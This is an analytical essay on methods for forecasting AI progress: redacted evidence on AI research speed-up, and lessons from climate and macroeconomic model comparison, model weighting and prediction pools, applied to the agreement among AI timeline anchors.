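The missing evidence also matters most for the part of the forecast furthest ahead. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. He also notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out, but outsiders can't retest those models.

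Even small differences between public and private wording can mislead a modeller. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence would be true of either 1.97 or 1.4, so someone who used it to filter the AI Futures Model's runs would have kept many slow runs that the private figures made unlikely.

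Forecasters have to work from the summary. Cotra analysed METR's report without having seen the unredacted version, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold that its securities filing said it "may imminently meet". The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Six weeks earlier, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. She thought that talk of outside groups "verifying" companies' claims was premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that can be verified and the methods for measuring the risks aren't settled. The same is true of AI's effect on research. METR used judgement to combine benchmark trends, surveys and interviews into its estimate, and another team couldn't repeat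 that step from the published numbers alone.

The problem will grow as forecasts depend more on what happens inside companies. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider their longer-range scenarios if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They think the companies are best placed to track this figure, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signals would be far less reliable. They also expect each company to be reluctant to share such figures if others don't, and suggest common standards, agreed voluntarily or with a government's help.

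### Whether open models forecast better

No study seems to compare the accuracy of open and closed forecasting models, in AI or in macroeconomics. The Warwick Bureau couldn't easily have done so, because it compared only models that teams had deposited with it. In *The Warwick ESRC macroeconomic modelling bureau*, Smith (1990) assessed the Bureau's record on model comparison, access, new methods and modelling standards, but not on whether forecasts had improved.

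The nearest evidence concerns research papers. The Economist Writing Every Day post *Most Published Research Findings Are Directionally Correct* discusses an attempt to replicate hundreds of social science papers, which found the results much more reliable than chance, though not precise. Economics and political science did best. The post advises readers to trust papers more when their data and code are public. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but careful researchers may be both more accurate and more willing to share, in which case publishing the files wouldn't improve a careless researcher's results.

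The events of 2026 are a reason not to treat openness as a sign of accuracy. The AI Futures Model, whose assumptions anyone can inspect, had implied that a speed-up as large as METR's was very unlikely. Anthropic had already published a figure close to METR's, using data that outsiders could not check. The comparison isn't even, because Anthropic was measuring its own speed-up at the time, while the model was forecasting from months earlier. Still, private information can easily improve a forecast more than good modelling practice does. But outsiders can't tell whether a closed forecast rests on such information, a bug or a commercial interest.

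A lack of known faults is better evidence that a model is sound when outsiders can read its code. Suppose half of all forecasting models contain a serious bug, and outsiders who study a model's code find such a bug 60% of the time. If they study an open model and find nothing, the chance that it has a serious bug falls from 50% to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. The chance stays at 50% for a closed model, and for an open model whose code nobody has read.

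## Comparing and weighting several models at once

The Warwick Bureau gave every model the same policy rules, so the remaining differences in their results came from the models themselves. Climate scientists and economists now run such comparisons on a larger scale and have also had to decide how to combine models whose results still differ.

### The same experiment in every climate model

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research centres around the world run an agreed set of experiments on their own climate models. Some experiments use a realistic scenario for future emissions, while others are deliberately artificial. In one artificial experiment, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year until it has doubled, which takes about 70 years. The warming at that point is the model's transient climate response. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, distinguish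 it from climate sensitivity, which measures the eventual warming.

The real atmosphere won't follow the 1% path exactly, but every model gets the same carbon dioxide, so differences in warming can't come from different guesses about emissions. Schmidt and Hausfather report in *Hot models and assessed warming* that the sensitivities of climate models have long ranged from about 2 °C to 4.7 °C. Differences in model structure can therefore more than double the warming from the same carbon dioxide.

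Nobody has organised an equivalent project for AI forecasting, but an artificial experiment would be easy to design. For example, each team could hold computing power and research staff constant and report how fast software still improves. In the equations of Kwa's simpler model, if software starts out improving fivefold a year and AI gives no extra help, the growth rate after t years is

g / (1 + βgt), where g = ln 5

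After three years, software would still be improving by a factor of 5 a year if β is 0, as in the AI 2027 model, but by only 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 1.3 if β is 1. Each team could then repeat the experiment with AI's help switched on, and the difference would measure the strength of its model's feedback loop. The models' published dates can't show this because each team also chose its own path for computing power.

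### Three models of an interest-rate rise

Volker Wieland and others at the Institute for Monetary and Financial Stability in Frankfurt built the *Macroeconomic Model Data Base*, an archive with much the same purpose as the Warwick Bureau. It now has more than 160 models on one platform, with files for replicating each.

Taylor and Wieland (2012), in *Surprising Comparative Properties of Monetary Models*, used the archive to compare three models of the American economy, published in 1993, 2005 and 2007. The models had different statistical methods and used data from different periods. Taylor and Wieland gave all three the same rule for how the central bank sets interest rates, then simulated an unexpected rise of one percentage point in the rate. In each model, output fell by about 0.35% at its lowest point, and inflation fell by about 0.2 points two or three quarters later. The models also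 nearly matched one another under a second rule.

The 2005 model responded about a quarter later than the others. Taylor and Wieland traced this to its assumptions that a rate change takes a quarter to affect the economy and that firms borrow to pay wages. When they removed both, its timing became more similar to that of the other models.

The models differed on the effects of other shocks to supply and demand, and an interest-rate rule designed to work best in one model could work badly in another. Taylor and Wieland got more reliable results by choosing the rule that did best on average across the models. Models that agree on one output can therefore differ on another, so two AI forecasting models could give the same date for an Automated Coder but very different dates for superintelligence.

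It is also unclear how much the agreement on output should count as evidence, because three models that share ideas can easily agree and be wrong. Taylor and Wieland describe the 2007 model as an extended version of the 2005 model. Many of the 2005 model's equations resemble those of the 1993 model, which Taylor built. Earlier comparisons, using other models built after 1993, found that a rate change had quite different effects.

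### One model, one vote

Climate scientists usually combine the CMIP models by averaging them with equal weights, which they call "model democracy". Equal weighting is defensible because nobody can score a projection for 2100 yet, and nobody knows how to judge a model's skill at projecting the future from how well it matches today's climate. Putting most of the weight on one or two models is risky because they may be the wrong ones. Even a poor model can improve the combined forecast if the other models are overconfident, because it widens the forecast's range.

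In *The end of model democracy?*, Knutti (2010) explains the main objection with the example of a host who reads a newspaper's weather forecast to decide whether to put up a tent for a garden party. Reading two more newspapers hardly helps, because they all take their forecasts from the same few weather models. The roughly 25 climate models in CMIP at the time had a similar problem. Several institutions had contributed two or three models that shared code, data and staff, and research suggested that the whole set behaved like only five to ten independent models.

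A simple formula explains how 25 models can amount to so few. Suppose the models' errors are equally large, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. The average of n models is then as accurate as the average of m independent ones, where

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 25 models have a correlation of 0.06, they are equivalent to about 10 independent models. If the correlation is 0.17, they are equivalent to about 5. Adding more models of the same kind can't raise the equivalent number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the limit in the second case is about 6.

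Knutti also doubts that the spread of the models measures the real uncertainty. Each team usually submits only its best model, all teams calibrate to the same observations, and nobody deliberately builds an extreme model. Modellers may also feel safer staying close to other models' results when a quantity can't be measured. Knutti thinks scientists would probably learn more from an extreme model, and from how it fails, than from another model near the consensus.

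But Knutti didn't think weighting was an easy solution. For most quantities, how well a model matched present observations had little or no relation to its projection. Giving more weight to models that agreed with one another would make the combined forecast overconfident.

### Weighting by accuracy and independence

Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, proposed a formula that gives less weight to models that match observations poorly and to models that resemble others:

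weight of model i = e^(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + the sum of e^(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²) over every other model j)

Dᵢ is the distance between model i's results and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the results of models i and j. The researcher chooses the constants σ_D, which sets how quickly a model's weight falls as Dᵢ grows, and σ_S, which sets how close two models must be to count as similar. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1.

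If model i has no close neighbours, the denominator is about 1 and has no effect. If the ensemble contains an exact copy of it, the denominator is 2, so the model and its copy each get half the weight. Adding a copy therefore doesn't change the combined forecast.

For example, suppose models A, B and C forecast a milestone for 2030, 2031 and 2040, and their distances from the observations are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. B is nearly a copy of A, so the two are only 0.15 apart, while both are 1 away from C. Both constants are 0.5. For A, the top of the fraction is e^(−0.16/0.25), or 0.53, and the bottom is 1 + 0.91 + 0.02 = 1.93, which gives 0.27. The same calculation gives 0.19 for B and 0.23 for C. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 39%, 28% and 33%.

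| Weighting | A (2030) | B (2031) | C (2040) | Average date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2033.7 |
| Accuracy only | 47% | 32% | 21% | 2032.4 |
| Independence only | 26% | 26% | 48% | 2035.1 |
| Both | 39% | 28% | 33% | 2033.6 |
| Both, with σ_D = 0.25 | 76% | 18% | 6% | 2030.8 |
| Both, with σ_D = 1 | 29% | 27% | 44% | 2034.7 |

The corrections for accuracy and independence happen to cancel here, so the fourth row is almost the same as the first. The last two rows matter more, because changing σ_D from 0.25 to 1 moves the average date by almost four years with the same models and observations.

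Knutti and colleagues tried the formula on Arctic sea ice in September. Some models simulated almost no ice today, and others projected more ice in 2100 than the Arctic has now, so the full range was too wide to draw a conclusion from. The weighted models indicated a nearly ice-free September by 2100 under a moderate emissions scenario, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres.

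The test used to choose σ_D doesn't need any future observations. It treats each model in turn as if it were the real world, weights the others by how closely they match it, and checks whether the weighted range includes that model's future. A range that is supposed to cover 90% of outcomes should include the "real" future about 90% of the time, which happened only when σ_D was at least 0.37. Keeping only one model per institution raised the minimum to 0.57, which would make the ranges about 20% wider.

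AI forecasters could run the same test now by treating one simulated run of a model as the real world, weighting the other models by how closely they match its pace of progress up to 2026, and checking whether the run's date for the main event falls within the weighted forecast's range. If it usually didn't across many runs, that would be a good reason not to weight AI models by near-term results. Passing the test wouldn't rule out an error that all the models share.

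Knutti and colleagues would prefer to test the weights on later data, for example by choosing them from data up to 1990 and checking them against 2020 data. They say this is rarely possible, partly because modellers have already used the later data to build their models. They also admit that the formula can unfairly penalise two independent models that resemble each other because both are right.

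*Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) weights climate models by how well they forecast observations left out of the fitting. It also describes a method that measures similarity between the models' projections instead of their simulations of the past. That method would be questionable for AI forecasts, because it would reduce the weight of every model whose date agreed with another's. According to *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), equal weighting persists despite growing evidence against it, and climate scientists have no consensus on how to use present observations to constrain projections more broadly.

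### The climate models that ran too hot

Equal weighting became harder to defend with the sixth phase of CMIP. Many of the new models had more detailed clouds and ice, and some were much more sensitive to carbon dioxide than earlier models. *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a Carbon Brief guest post explaining the argument in *Climate simulations*, reports that 18% of the new models had a sensitivity above 5 °C and 27% were more sensitive than any model of the previous phase.

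The hot models conflicted with other evidence. Studies found that they reproduced historical temperatures poorly, and the ones scientists tested on the last ice age also reproduced its temperatures poorly. A 2020 review combined historical observations, evidence about ancient climates and studies of physical processes, and estimated a 66% chance that climate sensitivity is between 2.6 °C and 4.1 °C.

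In its 2021 report, the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 °C to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 °C to 5 °C. To project warming, its scientists averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the new models by how well they matched observed warming. They combined this average with a much simpler model that they had set to match this sensitivity estimate. The resulting projections for 2100 were 0.2 °C to 0.7 °C lower than the plain average of the new models, depending on the emissions scenario, which is 15% to 29% less warming from the late 2010s onwards.

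According to Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues, the average of all the climate models had historically done better than any single model. This time the average was too high because too many of the models predicted too much warming. Researchers without the IPCC's resources can approximate its result by dropping every model whose transient climate response is outside 1.4 °C to 2.2 °C, which removes 40% of the models. The hot models remain useful for studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes.

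Satellite measurements show that the Earth's energy imbalance, the amount by which the energy it takes in exceeds the energy it gives off, grew from 2001 to 2023. Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb (2025) found in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* that models with low climate sensitivity fail to reproduce this trend. A scientist who weights models by past temperatures will therefore favour cooler models than one who weights them by the energy imbalance.

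The IPCC could correct its ensemble because it had evidence about climate sensitivity that didn't come from the models being weighted. AI forecasters have little such evidence about how much effective compute full automation requires. They have much better evidence about inputs such as the growth of computing power, and correcting those inputs has moved some models' forecast dates by a decade or more.

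### Prediction pools need many outcomes

Economists who forecast the same quantity repeatedly can let the outcomes set the weights. A prediction pool is a weighted average of several models' probabilities:

pool's probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. In *Optimal prediction pools*, Geweke and Amisano (2011) choose the weights that would have given the pool the best total logarithmic score on past outcomes.

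The best pool can leave out the model that scores best on its own. Geweke and Amisano give an example with three models and two outcomes. The table shows the probability each model gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Half 2, half 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 40% | 10% | 100% | 55% |
| Second outcome | 40% | 100% | 10% | 55% |
| Total log score | −1.83 | −2.30 | −2.30 | −1.20 |

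Model 1 has the best score on its own, but an equal mix of the other two beats it, because each does well where the other does badly. Giving Model 1 any weight in the mix would lower the mix's score.

In the 2009 working version of the paper, Geweke and Amisano tested six models of the American stock market on 7,324 daily returns from 1976 to 2005. The best model's log score was 19 points above the runner-up's, a likelihood ratio of about 180 million to 1, so someone who assumed that one of the six models was true would put almost all the weight on the best one. But a pool of the second- and fourth-ranked models scored 37 points higher than the best model, and a pool of all six, with weights recalculated every day from past data only, scored 48 points higher.

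The two methods give different answers because Bayes' rule, as applied so far, assumes that one of the models is true, while pooling allows for all of them being wrong and finds the most useful mixture. Pooling's assumption is more realistic for AI forecasting models, which all leave out something important.

Geweke and Amisano also found that weighting the three models in the best pool equally did almost as well as using the best weights. This only partly supports equal weighting, because they needed thousands of outcomes to identify those three models.

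We can't estimate useful pool weights from the main event an AI forecasting model predicts, because that event happens only once. Before it happens, every set of weights has the same score. Afterward, the pool's score is the logarithm of w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, which is highest when all the weight goes to the model that gave the outcome the highest probability. That model would get 100% of the weight even if its lead was tiny or due to luck. In the stock-market data, the weights fluctuated sharply at first, even with a new outcome every trading day.

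AI forecasters could instead fit a pool's weights to near-term questions, such as next year's uplift or revenue. Those weights would help with the main event only if the models that do well on near-term questions also do well on the main event. The survey of 2025 forecasts described earlier gave almost no support for that assumption. Forecasters could also replace the missing outcome with a crowd's forecast, but this would reward agreement with the crowd, as reciprocal scoring does.

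### Five AI models from two families

In 2023, Epoch AI's staff used their judgement to weight published AI timeline models. Among the models that reasoned from how AI is built, they found Cotra's Biological Anchors the most convincing. They had to rely on judgement because none of the models had a track record on the main event it forecast. But judgement can favour a widely admired model despite a serious error, and Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was already too low.

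Weighting models can't correct an error they all share. If every model gives an event too low a probability, their weighted average will also be too low, because it can't exceed the highest probability among them. Mixing Cotra's 10% chance of the main event by 2031 with Davidson's roughly 15% gives at most about 15%, whatever the weights.

The five AI models with published dates also aren't independent of one another. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE build on Biological Anchors, while the AI 2027 model and the AI Futures Model both use METR's trend and have some developers in common. A crude version of Knutti's correction would give each of these two families half the total weight.

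The dates refer to different events, so their average has no exact meaning, but it can show which corrections matter. The first column uses the central dates as first published, taking the later of the AI 2027 model's two. The second column changes only two dates. Cotra's becomes 2032, from the rough calculation with measured growth rates, and Davidson's becomes 2030, from Crox's rerun.

| | As first published | With newer inputs for Cotra and Davidson |
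|---|---|---|
| One vote per model | 2037 | 2031 |
| One vote per family | 2036 | 2030 or 2031 |

Updating the inputs moves the average by five or six years, while counting model families instead of individual models moves it by about a year at most. Anyone who wants to combine these models should therefore rerun the old ones with updated inputs before choosing weights, because otherwise the average mostly depends on how many of the models are old.

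### Three anchors in one model

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder is a small ensemble that blends dates from three anchors: uplift, revenue and time horizon. Each forecaster chose the weights, with uplift getting the most. Lifland and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that the anchors gave similar dates, but stressed that they were still very uncertain. Kokotajlo described the three answers as independent.

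The three anchors use different observations. Uplift comes mainly from surveys and studies of programmers, revenue from what customers pay, and time horizons from tests METR runs. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, that doesn't affect the company's revenue. Kokotajlo also says he guessed the parameters before calculating the dates, so he didn't simply choose numbers that agreed.

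But the anchors share much of the model. Each is only a way to estimate the capability an Automated Coder needs, and the same equations then determine how fast capability grows and when it reaches that level. For revenue, the forecasters fit a curve relating the leading company's revenue to AI capability, then guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone. For time horizons, they guess a task length instead. For uplift, they use how fast uplift is rising now to work out how much more capability AI needs to do all the coding.

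The project can measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which AI stood at 161 in August and was gaining 15 points a year. Suppose the three anchors place the Automated Coder 20, 22 and 24 points above that. At a constant pace, it would arrive in 16, 18 or 19 months. If a chip shortage immediately slowed growth to 10 points a year, it would arrive in 24, 26 or 29 months. The anchors would still agree closely, but the original forecasts would all have been at least eight months too early.

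Some of the data overlap too. Kokotajlo's doubling time for uplift relies on surveys of Anthropic's staff, adjusted using Anthropic's trend on the capabilities index, and the revenue curve depends on the same index. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used a median of five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, changing the guessed revenue at the milestone by a factor of ten moves the milestone's date by about 15 months. The time-horizon date depends even more on judgement, because the disputed doubling difficulty factor can move it by two decades. The three dates agree only for certain choices of these numbers.

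The same person makes all of those choices. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was 26 months earlier than Lifland's, though both used the same model and the same three anchors. If changing the forecaster moves the date much more than changing the anchor, the anchors probably agree in large part because of the forecaster's choices.

The formula for correlated models gives an idea of how much the agreement is worth. Suppose each anchor's date has a typical error of 18 months:

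| Correlation between the anchors' errors | Equivalent number of independent anchors | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 15 months |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 17 months |

Nobody has measured how correlated the errors are, but close agreement between the estimates is a clue. Three independent estimates with 18-month errors would typically span about 30 months. If the three dates are much closer together than that, the errors are smaller than 18 months, the forecasters were lucky, or the anchors share errors. Kokotajlo favors the first explanation, but the shared equations, data and judge make shared errors more likely.

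Kokotajlo then added a fourth method, based on the August grading of AI 2027. He put the real pace at about 75% of the scenario's, which implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027. Because this also agreed with the other three methods, he moved his median a month earlier. But the quantities he graded include uplift, revenue and time horizons, so much of the fourth method's evidence had already gone into the other three. Steele and Werndl warn against counting the same evidence twice in this way.

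Later events give some reason to doubt that the anchors were accurate because they agreed. If the forecasts that followed METR's November estimate are right, Lifland's August median, which was based on three anchors that agreed, was at least two years too late.

The same doubt applies to the wider agreement between surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, which Sarma and colleagues treat as independent methods. The people who answer surveys and trade on prediction markets can read the compute-based models, and everyone has seen the same new AI systems. Bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, as the reviewers propose, would probably add more independent information than another model built on METR's trend.

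The AI Futures Project could test whether its anchors are independent without waiting for an Automated Coder. It could ask three forecasters who haven't discussed the question to set one anchor each, without seeing the others' dates, and repeat this with different people in each role. It could also run the model with slower growth in computing power and report how far each anchor's date moves. If the dates still agreed when different people chose the numbers, the agreement would be much better evidence than it is now.
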